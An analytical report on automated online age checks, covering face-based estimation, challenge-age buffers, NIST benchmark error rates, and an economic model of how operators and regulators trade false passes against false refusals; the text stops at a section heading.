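# Automated age checks: their errors, the rules on those errors, and the incentives of the services that use them

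## How automated age checks work and the two ways they fail

An online service uses an automated age check to decide, usually with no human involved, whether a person is old enough to use the service. Age assurance is the general term for any method of establishing a user's age, or whether the user is above or below a set age. Some checks read a birth date from an identity document. Others estimate age from a picture of a face or from how a person uses an account. These checks have quickly become routine in some countries. In its *Report on the use of age assurance* (2026), the UK communications regulator Ofcom counted more than 69 million completed checks on a sample of 32 services in the second half of 2025, a 23-fold increase on the previous six months.

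Much of this checking follows from laws that set a minimum age, called the legal age, or L. Pornography is the usual example of a limit of 18. The UK's Online Safety Act 2023 requires services that publish it to use age checks good enough that children do not normally encounter it, and *Assessing Age Assurance Technologies* (Lueks, Dreyer and colleagues, 2026) dates a comparable German duty to 2002. The best-known limit for social media is 16, which Australia brought into force on 10 December 2025. The UK government announced a similar restriction in June 2026 and expects it to apply from spring 2027. Limits also apply to products such as alcohol, the example used in *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation* (Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues, 2024), which reports on an ongoing benchmark of age software at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). For alcohol, L is 21 in most of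 the United States.

An age check can block minors from a service entirely, or it can let a general service, such as a video site or a chatbot, keep its young users but give them a restricted version. Rescorla, Arnao and Cooper (2026), in *Age Assurance Online*, call the second approach "safer defaults". They expect minors to try harder to get round a block than a default that barely changes what they see.

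### What each method asks of the user

Self-declaration requires the least from users, who only type a birth date or tick a box. Nothing stops a twelve-year-old from giving a false answer. UK law sets the standard of "highly effective", and Ofcom's guidance lists self-declaration among the methods that cannot meet it.

Age verification establishes age from a record, usually an identity document. The user needs to have the document and, in most online versions, must also show their face so that the system can check that the document is theirs. ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2025), the international standard that sets out a vocabulary for age assurance, requires the system to check that the document is genuine, belongs to the user, and has not expired or been revoked. The system then calculates the user's age from their date of birth. Many people have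 no such document, and minors are especially likely to lack one. This makes a limit of 16 harder to enforce with documents than a limit of 18, because 16- and 17-year-olds then have to prove that they are old enough.

Age estimation software guesses a person's age from their face, so almost anyone with a phone camera can attempt the check, including people without identity documents. Rescorla and colleagues stress that the software cannot reliably tell a person just above the age limit from a person just below it.

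Age inference uses data the service already holds, so users don't have to submit anything at the time of the check. *Amid legal battles, social media companies are trying harder* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Instagram's clues include posts about birthdays or school, the posts a person likes or lingers on, who their friends are and when they log in. An account that is inactive during school hours probably belongs to a pupil. YouTube relies on watch histories. Inference cannot determine a new visitor's age because the service has no history for them. Services therefore tend to combine it with other methods. When YouTube began inferring the ages of its US viewers, users who disagreed with the result could dispute it with a government ID, a selfie or a credit card, as Android Authority's *PSA* (2025) reported.

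Sources use these names differently. Biometric Update's *How we talk when we talk about age assurance*, a trade-press article, says people still routinely confuse "age assurance" with "age verification". ISO/IEC counts the analysis of behaviour as a form of estimation and keeps "inference" for verified facts that indirectly imply an age, whereas Ofcom uses "inference" for the kind of behavioural guesswork that Instagram does. NIST uses "age verification" for software that looks at a face and returns a yes or a no, without any document. This often differs little from estimation. Rijo's *Explaining facial age estimation* (2026) reports that in the first published round of the NIST benchmark, five of the six developers produced the yes or no by comparing their age estimator's output with the age limit.

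### A face-based check, step by step

The service asks for camera access, and the user takes a selfie or a short video. A face detector then locates the head in the frame so that the later steps process only the face.

The software next runs liveness detection, which tests whether a living person is in front of the camera. Without it, a child could hold up a photograph of a parent. The software may look for involuntary signs, such as the way skin absorbs light, or ask the user to turn their head or change pose in some other way. These checks address what a person shows to the camera, but a different attack bypasses the camera and feeds forged video straight into the software. This is easier on a desktop computer than on a phone because most phones restrict what their owners can install.

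In the third step, a neural network trained on photographs of people of known age estimates the person's age from the image, in whole years or fractions depending on the system. According to Ofcom's guidance, the estimate normally comes with a margin, so an estimate of 25 with a margin of two years places the person between 23 and 27. This process doesn't identify the person. It needs only one image, which the supplier can then delete, whereas face recognition compares two images to decide whether they show the same person.

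Age estimates can vary between images of the same person. Hanaoka and colleagues ran age software over the frames of a 60-second phone video of one author, and the estimates shifted considerably even while he sat almost motionless. They shifted more when he talked, smiled or frowned. The researchers also used photographs that the artist Noah Kalina has taken of himself every day since 2000. The software mostly overestimated his age, often by around five years, and continued to do so as he aged. Varying errors and consistent errors need different remedies. A second selfie may correct an error caused by a frown, but it will do little for someone whose age the software consistently underestimates. Retakes also give a 17-year-old another chance of getting an estimate high enough to pass.

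Because of this noise, operators usually compare the estimate with a challenge age, T, rather than with the legal age, L. T is the estimated age a person must reach to pass without a further check, and the gap between T and L is the buffer. With L = 18 and no buffer, a 17-year-old gets through if the software guesses one year too high. With T = 25, it has to guess eight years too high. NIST describes 25 as a common setting for a limit of 18, and Rijo calls it standard. Eric Rescorla puts typical buffers lower, at two to five years, in his 2026 Educated Guesswork blog post *Understanding age assurance accuracy*. Ofcom found that some services had left out liveness detection or the challenge age.

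A person whose estimate falls below T goes on to a fallback check, which may use a scan of an identity document, a credit card, a lookup with the mobile phone operator or a digital identity wallet. Many services arrange these methods in what the industry calls a waterfall, starting with the easiest for the user and sometimes ending with an appeal to a human. ISO/IEC calls the use of independent methods one after another "successive validation".

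### Three people at the same check

Suppose three people try to enter an adult site with a minimum age of 18 and a challenge age of 25. The site accepts only identity documents as a fallback.

| Person | Estimated age | Face check | Fallback check | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 17-year-old | 26 | Passes | Not needed | False pass |
| 19-year-old with an identity document | 22 | Does not pass | Passes | False refusal, then entry |
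| 19-year-old with no identity document | 22 | Does not pass | Cannot complete it | False refusal, then final exclusion |

The 17-year-old is a false pass, meaning someone below the legal age whom the check lets through. The software was wrong by nine years, and nobody involved is likely to find out, because the visit looks like an adult's to the site and the 17-year-old has no reason to complain. False passes can also happen at the fallback stage, such as when an older friend supplies a card or a face. Each extra method a site accepts gives a determined minor another way to try to get round the check.

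Both 19-year-olds get a false refusal, meaning that the automated check does not pass someone at or above the legal age. The software estimated their age as 22, which is three years too high and above 18, but the site still stopped them because its challenge age is 25. A correct estimate of 19 would have had the same result. With these settings, more accurate software would refuse people aged 18 to 24 more consistently, and only a lower challenge age would change that.

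These refusals still seem to be errors, even though the site planned them and even if young adults ought to expect them. The 19-year-old is legally entitled to enter, and the buffer keeps her out because the software is imprecise. Hanaoka and colleagues consider giving less weight to refusals of people between L and T, but reject the idea because the challenge age exists only to make up for the software's imperfection.

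The 19-year-old with an identity document loses a few minutes and has to hand over a document she might have preferred to keep to herself, while the one without it is still kept out. This is final exclusion, which occurs when a person at or above the legal age is kept out even after the fallback check or gives up before completing it. The people who give up matter because many users dislike giving a large technology company their passport or driving licence.

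Rescorla argues in Educated Guesswork that age checks are meant to tell people who are old enough from people who are not. Judged by that purpose, a system that turns away the 19-year-old because she has no document makes the same mistake as one that turns her away for looking young. Some engineers would not count the missing document as an error, because the check never examined her. They would call it a "failure to enroll", which Rescorla concedes is technically correct. By his figure, about 9% of US adults have no valid driver's licence, though some of them will have a passport.

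Final exclusion therefore depends on all the methods a site offers, not only on the error rate of its face software. The 19-year-old without a document might get in if the site also accepted a credit card or a mobile operator's record. NIST measures false refusals and calls their weighted average "inconvenience", which is a fair word for a delay but understates being shut out. On services that use safer defaults, the equivalent of final exclusion is an adult who cannot leave the version meant for teenagers. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes adult ChatGPT users in that position.

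### Two opposite meanings of "false positive"

It helps to check which error a writer means by "false positive" or "false negative". NIST uses "false positive" when a person's true age is below L but the estimate is at or above T, so a child is let through. A false negative is someone of legal age whom the software places below T. Ortutay, reporting for the Associated Press, also uses "false positive" for minors whom a system identifies as over 18.

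Elsewhere, "false positive" means the reverse. CaraComp's *Age Verification Failures* (2026), from the news pages of a company that sells face-recognition software, uses the term for an adult wrongly flagged as a child. CaraComp's *Meta Age Verification* (2026), published on the same website seven weeks earlier, uses it for a teenager wrongly accepted as an adult.

Either error can reasonably be called a "false positive", because a test is positive when it finds what it is looking for, and an age check can be described as looking for adults or for children. A "3% false positive rate" can therefore mean that three in every hundred minors get in, or that three in every hundred adults are refused. Medical usage adds to the confusion, because a positive result in medicine usually means that something is wrong. The international ISO/IEC standard defines a false positive as a measured value that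 is positive when the correct one is negative, but does not specify which answer is the positive one. Rescorla avoids the problem by writing "false accept" and "false reject", which correspond to false pass and false refusal.

### Who wants what from the check

The operator is the service that must keep underage people out and decides how its check is set. It wants to satisfy the law while losing as few customers as possible. Ofcom found that traffic to many pornography sites fell sharply after they introduced checks, which reduced revenue, especially for sites that depend on advertising. The supplier, the company that makes or runs the software, wants operators to buy more checks. The Star's *The Internet is starting to card everyone* (2026) describes the business as lucrative. With ChatGPT, the operator is OpenAI and the supplier is Persona, which examines the user's ID or selfie and sends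 OpenAI only a yes or a no.

Regulators want to keep minors out by means that adults will tolerate. Lueks and colleagues divide this into three demands that often conflict: the check has to work, its side effects on privacy and access must be proportionate, and people have to accept it, since users who resent a check have a reason to evade it. Adult users want to get in quickly and reveal little. Underage users often want to get in too, and have more time than anyone else involved to work out how.

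## Theory: how the challenge age trades one error for the other

Once an operator has chosen its age-estimation software, the challenge age T is the main setting it still controls. With any estimator, raising T lets fewer underage people through but stops more people who are old enough.

Suppose the software has already estimated the age of everyone who will visit a site this week. With T = 22, everybody with an estimate of 22 or more passes. If the operator raises T to 25, people with estimates from 22 to just under 25 no longer pass, and nobody new does. Some of them are under 18, so false passes fall, and the rest are adults, so false refusals rise. Changing T therefore can't reduce both errors at once, although better software can.

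### How fast each error changes

As the challenge age rises, false passes fall quickly at first because they come from unusually large mistakes. NIST's report cards for individual algorithms use FPR(x, y) for the share of x-year-olds whom the software estimates to be at least y, so FPR(17, 25) is the share of 17-year-olds who get past a challenge age of 25. For regula-000, an algorithm that Regula Forensics submitted to the benchmark in July 2025, Hanaoka and colleagues put that share at 2.4%, and at 0.5% for a challenge age of 28. Because so few 17-year-olds still pass at that point, each further year of buffer stops fewer additional children.

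False refusals don't level off in the same way. Most of them come from the buffer, as they did for the two 19-year-olds in the earlier example. NIST's summary figure for adults gives equal weight to each of the 54 ages from 18 to 71. Seven of those ages, or 13.0%, are below 25, and regula-000 refuses 12.6% of adults at T = 25. Ten, or 18.5%, are below 28, and it refuses 19.0% at T = 28. Because the refusal rate is close to the share of adults younger than T, an operator can predict most of its false refusals from its customers' ages, without knowing anything about the software.

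One way of counting errors makes the trade-off between them seem to disappear. *Facial Age Estimation for Age Fraud Detection in National ID Systems* (Athar, Koner and colleagues, 2026) tested an age estimator on photographs from Aadhaar, India's national identity programme. With an exact cut-off at 18, the software placed 5.67% of minors above the limit and 2.35% of adults below it. The study then added a margin of 1.8 years on each side of 18 and sent everyone whose estimate fell within it to a document check. The error rates fell to 2.15% for minors and 0.78% for adults.

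The error rates dropped because the new ones count only confident errors. An adult with an estimated age of 19 goes to the document check and no longer counts as an error, whereas NIST would record a false refusal. The choice makes sense for Aadhaar, where the software only flags cases for staff to review and documents remain the main evidence of age. On an adult website, many customers leave at the document check, so excluding them from the error rate would hide most of the cost to the site. The minors in the Indian test also include small children, whom the software has little trouble with, so the rates are a poor guide to its accuracy on 16- and 17-year-olds.

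### NIST's two weighted measures

An operator needs one number for each error, but error rates differ by age. A 14-year-old is much less likely to pass for 25 than a 17-year-old is. Hanaoka and colleagues combine the rates for single ages into two weighted averages, which they call ineffectiveness and inconvenience:

Ineffectiveness(T) = Σ wᵢ · pᵢ · FPRᵢ(T) ÷ Σ wᵢ · pᵢ, with both sums over all ages i below L

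Inconvenience(T) = Σ wᵢ · pᵢ · FNRᵢ(T) ÷ Σ wᵢ · pᵢ, with both sums over all ages i from L upwards

The symbols have these meanings:

- i is a person's true age in whole years, and Σ is the instruction to add up the terms for every age in the range.
- wᵢ is the share of the population that is i years old.
- pᵢ is the likelihood that a person of that age tries to get through the check. For adults it is the likelihood that they use the service at all.
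- FPRᵢ(T) is the share of i-year-olds below L whom the software estimates at T or older, meaning the false-pass rate for that age.
- FNRᵢ(T) is the share of i-year-olds at or above L whom the software estimates below T, meaning the false-refusal rate for that age.

Dividing by Σ wᵢ · pᵢ keeps each result between 0 and 1. An ineffectiveness of 0.02 means that 2% of underage attempts succeed, given the assumed mix of ages.

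That mix depends heavily on pᵢ. Hanaoka and colleagues assume that attempts become more common as children approach the age limit, L. In their example, with L = 18 and a constant α of 0.6, 60% of 17-year-olds would try but only 1.1% of 13-year-olds. They call the model "ad hoc" and expect local analysts to replace it.

The printed formula, pᵢ = α · exp(L − 1 − i) ÷ exp(L − 1), does not produce those values. It simplifies to α · exp(−i), which gives about 0.000000025 instead of 0.6 at age 17 and makes a 13-year-old 55 times as likely to try as a 17-year-old. The formula that matches the text is pᵢ = α · exp(i − (L − 1)), which gives 0.6 at 17 and 0.011 at 13.

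The published results appear to use the formula as printed rather than the intended weights, so the error seems to be more than a harmless misprint. NIST also publishes false-pass rates for single ages, so anyone can redo the averages. For the algorithm roc-000 at T = 25, the rates are 2.0% at age 14, 3.7% at 15, 6.3% at 16 and 10.3% at 17. If each age has the same share of the population, the printed formula averages these to 3.0%, which is the ineffectiveness in NIST's table, while the intended formula gives 8.5%. The printed formula also reproduces the published figures for much weaker algorithms, such as viante-000 at 12.8% and hzailu-001 at 29.3%.

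The August 2025 ineffectiveness figures are therefore weighted as if 14-year-olds made most of the attempts, so they understate false passes for a service whose underage visitors are mostly 16 or 17. For regula-000 at T = 25, the published figure is 0.3%, while the intended weights give 1.9%.

A later result fits this reading. According to Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains*, the lowest false-pass rate at T = 25 in the May 2026 edition was 1.7%, for an algorithm from the company Dermalog. That is a small improvement on 1.9%, whereas a rise from 0.3% would mean the whole field had become much worse, so NIST has probably changed how it averages the ages.

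### A worked example

Suppose 100,000 people try to enter a site with an age limit of 18. Of these, 10,000 are underage and 90,000 are adults whose ages are spread evenly from 18 to 71. The site uses regula-000. Multiplying NIST's published averages by these numbers gives the following results.

| Challenge age | False passes among 10,000 | False refusals among 90,000 | Extra adults refused per extra child stopped |
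| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 22 | 210 | 6,210 | |
| 25 | 30 | 11,340 | 28.5 |
| 28 | 10 | 17,100 | 288 |
| 31 | 10 | 22,950 | No visible gain |

Raising T from 22 to 25 stops 180 more children and refuses 5,130 more adults, or about 28 adults for each child. Raising it from 25 to 28 stops only 20 more children and refuses another 5,760 adults, or 288 for each child. The two increases refuse similar numbers of extra adults because each adds three birth years to the buffer.

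The ratio of 288 is imprecise because NIST rounds its averages to three decimal places. The true reduction in false passes could be anywhere from 10 to 30 per 10,000, which would put the ratio between 192 and 576. Sampling error widens that range. Rounding matters much less for the step from 22 to 25, where the ratio stays between 27 and 30.

The ages of the children affect the result more than the rounding does. Under NIST's intended weights, 17-year-olds make most of the attempts, and regula-000 lets through about 187 of the 10,000 children at T = 25 and 43 at T = 28. The step from 25 to 28 therefore stops 144 children and challenges the same 5,760 adults, so it challenges 40 adults for each child it stops instead of 288. The same correction isn't possible for the step from 22, because NIST's summary breaks down false passes by single year only for 25 and 28. An operator that relied on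 the published average could easily conclude that a challenge age of 28 was pointless, although it would stop most of the 17-year-olds who still get through at 25.

The ratio of extra adults refused to extra children stopped also depends on how many underage people try to enter. It equals the number of adults divided by the number of underage visitors, multiplied by the rise in the false-refusal rate and divided by the fall in the false-pass rate. With 1,000 underage attempts and 99,000 adults, there are 99 adults for every child instead of nine. Raising the challenge age from 22 to 25 would then refuse about 314 more adults for each additional child stopped. Two services with the same software, legal limit and attitude to risk can therefore sensibly choose different challenge ages if one attracts a larger share of underage visitors.

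A site whose adult customers are mostly in their early twenties faces a worse trade-off than the table shows. If half of its adults were under 25, the site would refuse about half of them at T = 25, instead of an eighth.

### What a profit-seeking operator would choose

Let k be what the operator expects to lose from each false pass, and let ℓ be what it loses from each adult refused. Raising T pays as long as

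k ÷ ℓ > extra adults refused ÷ extra children stopped.

With the published averages, an operator would raise its challenge age from 22 to 25 if a false pass cost it more than 28.5 times as much as a refusal, and then to 28 only if a false pass cost it more than 288 times as much.

A regulator will notice only some false passes, so the expected penalty for each one is q · f, where q is the probability of detection and f is the penalty if it is detected. The operator may also earn revenue r from an underage visitor it lets through. Its net cost per false pass is therefore k = q · f − r. If r is larger than q · f, the operator makes money on false passes on average and has no financial reason to use a buffer.

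A share s of refused adults leave, and the operator loses revenue v from each. The rest go on to the fallback check, for which the operator pays a fee c per person. The average loss per refused adult is therefore ℓ = s · v + (1 − s) · c. The model leaves out children who pass the fallback check with somebody else's document.

As an invented example, suppose that 40% of refused adults leave, losing the operator $5 each, and that the rest take a fallback check costing $0.25. Each refusal then costs the operator $2.15 on average, nearly all of it from lost customers. If each underage visitor brings in $1 and the regulator detects one false pass in a hundred, the penalty per detected child would have to exceed about $6,200 before the operator raised the challenge age from 22 to 25, and about $62,000 before it raised the age from 25 to 28. Halving the chance of detection would double both figures.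 Persuading more adults to complete the fallback check would lower them, so an operator with an easy fallback loses less money by making its face check stricter.

Age checks are one case of a wider problem, in which a firm screens people or material with error-prone software and the two kinds of error cost it different amounts. *An Economic Model of Intermediary Liability* (Grimmelmann and Zhang, 2023) models a platform that knows only the probability that a user's post is harmful. The platform can remove the post, leave it up or pay to find out for certain. An age check offers nearly the same options, with the fallback check as the paid investigation. The main difference is that the customer bears part of the burden of the fallback check, by spending time and handing over a document, so the operator has less reason to use it sparingly.

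How the operator earns its money also matters. *Social Media, Content Moderation, and Technology* (2021) models platforms whose moderation software errs in both directions, and compares those funded by advertising with those funded by subscriptions. Applied to age checks, an advertising-funded site may earn a little from every underage visitor, while a subscription site earns nothing from a child who cannot pay. In the model in *Platform Liability Rules* (Hua and Spier, 2023), more users likewise bring more revenue from advertising or data, but also more harm.

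### Why the operator's best setting is not society's

The operator's calculation omits the harm that a false pass does to the child. It also omits what refused adults lose beyond the money they would have brought in, such as their time, their privacy or access to the service. Call the harm to the child h, after subtracting any benefit of the visit, and call the uncounted loss to an adult u. From society's point of view, raising T is worthwhile as long as

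h ÷ (ℓ + u) > extra adults refused ÷ extra children stopped.

Fines don't appear in this version because they only move money from the operator to the state.

An operator that ignores the harm to children will tend to set T too low, and one that ignores the losses of adults will tend to set it too high. Theory alone can't show which effect is larger. Suppose each refusal costs the operator $2.15, as before, and costs the adult another $3. If a false pass does $500 of harm, society should accept up to 97 refusals to prevent a false pass, so T = 25 is better than T = 22. An operator whose expected penalty is only $20 would stay at 22. Now suppose the harm is $100 and the operator's expected penalty, net of revenue, is also $100. Society should accept at most 19 refusals to prevent a false pass and stay at 22, but the operator will accept 46 and move to 25.

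In the second case, making a firm pay for exactly the harm it causes, which sounds like the textbook remedy, goes wrong because the firm pays for only one of its two errors. *Collateral Censorship and the Limits of Intermediary Immunity* (Wu, 2011) discusses a closely related problem, "collateral censorship", in which a private intermediary suppresses other people's speech to avoid liability for it. A message board that could be sued for defamation would delete true accusations along with false ones, because it gains little from a true accusation even though the accusation's author gains a lot. An adult site likewise gains little from any single visitor.

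Wu would give message boards immunity from liability, but his argument doesn't fully apply to age checks. He limits it to laws written for original speakers and then applied to intermediaries, whereas a duty to check ages falls on the operator from the start. *Foundations for Platform Liability*, an article in the Notre Dame Law Review, disputes the case for broad immunity more generally. It denies both that market incentives are enough to make platforms police bad actors and that liability must have harmful chilling effects.

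*Holding Platforms Liable* (Hua and Spier, 2023) models a platform that connects users with firms, some of which are harmful, and that can spend money on finding and removing the harmful ones. Without liability, the platform spends too little. If the harmful firms can't pay for the damage they do, making the platform liable helps, but full liability can make it spend too much, so partial liability may be best. Underage users resemble these firms in that a regulator can't realistically recover money from them. But the analogy is loose, because the platform in the model overspends by ignoring the profits of the harmful firms it removes, whereas an age check turns away adults who have done nothing wrong.

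The same logic gives a rough formula for the right penalty on age checks. The operator will choose society's setting if the expected penalty q · f equals r + h · ℓ ÷ (ℓ + u). The expected penalty should cancel the revenue from the child and charge the operator a fraction of the harm. That fraction shrinks as refusals become more painful for adults.

A regulator could instead penalise both errors. *Improving Section 230, Preserving Democracy and Protecting Free Speech* (2023) proposes something of this kind for content moderation, with an allowed error rate that covers both material the filter wrongly passes and material it wrongly blocks. Unlike a reduced fine, this approach would give operators of age checks a reason to add fallback methods, which make refusals less harmful for everyone, because the operators would have to pay for excluded adults.

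Automated screening under one-sided liability has the longest history in copyright law. *Great Disappearance Acts Generative Search and Shadow Banning* (2026) describes online services that once left up too much infringing material and then began to block too much, to avoid lawsuits from copyright holders. The model predicts this shift when detection is likely, as it is in copyright, because copyright holders search for their own works and complain when they find them. The pressure to block too much may be much weaker for age checks, since nobody searches for the 17-year-olds who got into an adult site.

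*Efficient copyright filters for online hosting platforms* (De Chiara, Manna and colleagues, 2024) uses this difference. In its model, a filter of strictness e blocks a share e of infringing uploads and a smaller or equal share, γ · e, of lawful ones. The paper proposes that regulators judge the filter partly by how many takedowns follow from copyright holders' notices, and that copyright holders be fined for inaccurate notices to keep this measure reliable. Age checks have no equivalent source of notices. The trade-off is also worse for age checks, because γ stays fixed as the copyright filter becomes stricter, while the number of adults refused per child stopped rises with T.

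### Penalties that do not depend on the number of children

The model so far assumes that each false pass adds to the expected penalty, but real fines appear to follow from a judgement that the operator's system was inadequate, with no set amount per child. Under the European Commission's guidelines, as Lueks and colleagues describe them, an age check is assessed on qualities such as accuracy, robustness and non-discrimination.

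Suppose a regulator treats T = 25 as adequate and anything lower as inadequate. An operator at 22 compares the expected fine, a lump sum, with the whole cost of moving to 25. With the invented figures above, that move costs about $11,000 for every 100,000 visitors. If the expected fine is larger, the operator moves to 25 and stops there, because going to 28 would refuse more adults without reducing the fine. If the expected fine is smaller, the operator stays at 22 or drops the buffer altogether. Economists would call this a negligence rule, under which a firm pays only if its care falls below a standard. Under strict liability, the firm would pay for all the harm, however careful it had been.

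Under a standard, a regulator can easily confirm that a site has an age check, a contract with a known supplier and a fallback, but it needs test users of known age to measure the false-pass rate. *X-rated Compliance Theater* (2026), a security study of age checks on adult websites in Europe, suggests that sites may prefer mechanisms that are easy to integrate and "defensible from a compliance perspective", even if determined minors can get round them. The study offers this hypothesis about motives as a reason for testing the sites, but it follows from the incentives. If a visible process protects an operator from fines, the operator has little reason to consider the actual error rate.

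Some laws go further and specify the method. *Adequately Tailoring Age Verification Regulations* (2026) counts 16 US states that explicitly require age verification through government-issued identification. An operator that sends every visitor straight to a document check has no challenge age to set. In the model, this is equivalent to an infinitely wide buffer, and only adults who have a document and are willing to show it get in.

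The simple model therefore describes poorly how operators are likely to respond to current rules, but it still shows what those rules leave out. Under either a fixed standard or a required method, an operator's only reason to care how many adults it turns away is the lost revenue.

### Why a buffer works badly at 16

A buffer relies on the fallback check to let in the people it wrongly stops. It is at least plausible that the fallback can do this when the limit is 18. When the limit is 16, the people wrongly stopped include the many 16- and 17-year-olds who have no documents, and they can't use a credit card to prove their age because only adults can hold one.

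NIST's figures show that a large buffer would shut out nearly all 16- and 17-year-olds. At T = 25, regula-000 passes 1.2% of 16-year-olds and 2.4% of 17-year-olds. These low rates are a success if the age limit is 18, because each pass is an error, but if the limit is 16, both groups are entitled to enter and the software would still refuse almost 99% of the 16-year-olds.

No operator has to use 25 for a limit of 16, but a smaller buffer has the same problem in a milder form. Suppose the software overestimates as often as it underestimates. With T = 16, it passes about half of the people who have just turned 16 and nearly half of those about to. Any buffer above that means refusing more than half of the new 16-year-olds. How many of them stay out then depends on documents. If the face check refused 90% of 16-year-olds and 40% of them had no document that the service accepted, 36% would remain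 excluded even if everyone else patiently completed the fallback check. (These percentages are again only an illustration.)

In the notation above, u is much larger at 16, because refusal more often means losing access rather than a few minutes' delay. This lowers the number of refusals worth accepting to stop one child, and so lowers the best T. The operator then has to tolerate more false passes among 14- and 15-year-olds. A better estimator would help, and so would a fallback that 16-year-olds can use, such as a digital credential issued through schools. Without such a fallback, a service with a limit of 16 can protect 14- and 15-year-olds only by excluding many 16-year-olds.

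### Predictions that evidence can test

1. Operators will settle on the challenge ages or methods that regulators and standards mention, and will keep them when their software improves. If operators instead responded to a cost per false pass, those with more accurate software would tend to use smaller buffers, because each extra year would stop fewer children. Comparing the settings of similar services that use different software would separate the two explanations.

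2. Enforcement that measures false passes, for instance with underage testers, will reduce them and increase false refusals on the same services. Enforcement that only asks whether a check exists will produce many more checks and a much smaller fall in false passes.

3. Services with a limit of 16 will use smaller buffers than services with a limit of 18, or will rely less on faces. Where they do use a small buffer, 14- and 15-year-olds will pass in large numbers. Where they keep a large one, final exclusion will be most common among 16- and 17-year-olds without documents.

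## Benchmarks on stored photographs: accuracy near the age limit

NIST measures the accuracy of age-estimation software by running it on about 11 million stored photographs of people of known age. The test opened in September 2023 and has no closing date. Developers from any country can enter for free, and each can submit a new algorithm at most once every four months. They send compiled software, which NIST runs on its own computers as a black box, without asking how it works. The August 2025 edition of NIST's report, by Hanaoka and colleagues, gives results for 33 algorithms from 20 developers.

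The photographs come from four US government sources, which NIST uses for different purposes.

| Source | Photographs | Conditions | Main use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Visa applications in Mexico | 6.2 million | Small images, some of them photographs of printed photographs | Repeating a test from 2014; measuring errors for children |
| Police mugshots | 1.5 million | Standard equipment, mostly sharp and well lit | Accuracy on good photographs |
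| Immigration offices | 1.1 million | Fixed camera and lighting, plain background, no glasses | Errors at a challenge age |
| Border crossings | 2.7 million | Webcam, taken in a hurry, faces often turned or dark | Effect of poor image quality |

Some of these collections are better than others for testing accuracy near an age limit. The mugshots come with only a year of birth, so a person's true age is uncertain by up to a year, which is a lot when the test is whether somebody is 17 or 18. NIST's false-pass rates for single years of age come from the immigration office photographs, in which the youngest people are 14. They cover people born in 34 countries in Africa, Asia and Eastern Europe. Hanaoka and colleagues used birthplace as a stand-in for ethnicity, so they left out countries where it is a poor guide, such as the United Kingdom, France and the United States. The rates therefore don't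 directly measure errors for teenagers born in the countries whose age-check laws have attracted the most attention.

### Accuracy since 2014

The usual measure of accuracy is the mean absolute error (MAE), the average gap between estimated and true age, whether the estimate is too high or too low. If the software estimates 15 for one 18-year-old and 21 for another, its MAE for the two is three years. When NIST first tested age estimation, in 2014, the best algorithm had an MAE of 4.3 years, and 67% of its estimates fell within five years of the true age.

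NIST has since run newer algorithms on the same visa photographs. The best of the first six, in May 2024, had an MAE of 3.1 years, and by August 2025 an algorithm called regula-000 had reached 2.6. But nine of the 33 algorithms in the August 2025 edition had a larger MAE than the 2014 winner, and none of the 33 came closer to the true age than that winner on more than 67% of the photographs.

False passes at a challenge age of 25 have fallen faster. In the first round, the lowest rate on the immigration-office photographs was 4.7%, according to Biometric Update's *Biometric age estimation graduates with high marks from NIST ACCS*. In August 2025, the lowest rate for 17-year-olds was 1.9%, for idemia-002 from the French company Idemia. In May 2026, Biometric Update reported 1.7% for Dermalog, the most recent figure.

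These three figures seem to measure the same thing. The highest and lowest rates that Biometric Update gave for the first round are identical to those that Hanaoka and colleagues list for 17-year-olds with the same two algorithms. The 1.7% is therefore probably also a rate for 17-year-olds alone. This explanation is simpler than a change in how NIST averages the ages.

If so, the best result improved by more than half in the first 15 months but barely changed in the next nine. The latest figure has a margin of error of plus or minus one percentage point, so the drop from 1.9% to 1.7% may not be a real improvement. Developers with less accurate software can still catch up quickly, though. Dermalog's January 2025 algorithm had passed 15.2% of 17-year-olds. NIST was still adding entries in July 2026, when it published a report card for software from the US company Bynn Intelligence.

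### Why average error is a poor guide to an age limit

Suppose two algorithms each estimate the ages of a hundred 17-year-olds. The first is wrong by two years for everyone, so all its estimates are 15 or 19. The second is exactly right for 80 of them and ten years too high for the other 20. Both have a mean absolute error (MAE) of two years. With a challenge age of 25, the first lets nobody through and the second lets through 20.

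Only large overestimates cause false passes at this setting, and MAE doesn't show how common they are. Hanaoka and colleagues therefore say that MAE is not an appropriate measure for checking whether someone is above an age limit. Their results include pairs of algorithms much like the invented pair. For boys aged 14 to 17 in the immigration-office photographs, unissey-001 had a slightly lower MAE than roc-001 (3.4 years versus 3.6), but it estimated that 10.7% of them were 25 or over, compared with 1.3% for roc-001.

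Rankings also depend on the measure. Biometric Update's *Regula tops NIST facial age estimation benchmark in first appearance* reported that regula-000, when it first appeared in NIST's benchmark, ranked first for mean absolute error (MAE) across regions of birth, second for false passes at a challenge age of 25, and third for MAE at ages 13 to 16. An operator choosing software for an age limit of 18 would want the ranking for false passes.

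The study of India's Aadhaar programme by Athar and colleagues shows that an algorithm with a respectable average error can still misclassify many people at an age limit. On 283,515 enrolment photographs, the software had an MAE of 2.94 years. With an exact cut-off at 60, the age at which some old-age pensions begin, it placed 21.4% of people aged 60 or over below the limit, compared with 2.35% of adults placed below 18.

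Part of the difference arises because age is harder to estimate from older faces. The MAE is 3.76 years for people aged 55 to 65, compared with 2.07 years for those aged 15 to 20. Another part comes from the sample's age range. The photographs stop at age 75, so everybody in the older group is within about 15 years of the limit, while most adults are so far above 18 that even a large error doesn't put them below it. The 21.4% is an average over the whole group, and people who have just turned 60 almost certainly do worse.

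The remaining cause is a tendency to err in the same direction for people of similar age. The software underestimated people aged 60 and over by 2.2 years on average and slightly overestimated people under 20. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. When a face could plausibly belong to someone aged 14 or 24, a guess between the two keeps the average error low, so estimates for the youngest and oldest people move towards the middle of the age range.

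This drift makes false passes more likely in an age check, because the software overestimates teenagers' ages. Its size depends heavily on the photographs. Athar and colleagues also retrained their software on several public collections. It then overestimated the ages of people under 20 by an average of 0.8 years in one set of mugshots and 5.8 years in a set of celebrity photographs, a gap they attribute to celebrity styling. This suggests that teenagers who use clothes and makeup to look older would get higher estimates than they would in an immigration office.

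The "true" ages in all the Indian figures are based on the birth dates that people declared when they enrolled, and the software exists to catch false declarations. The figures therefore measure how well the software agrees with the records, including the wrong ones.

### How errors change from 14 to 20

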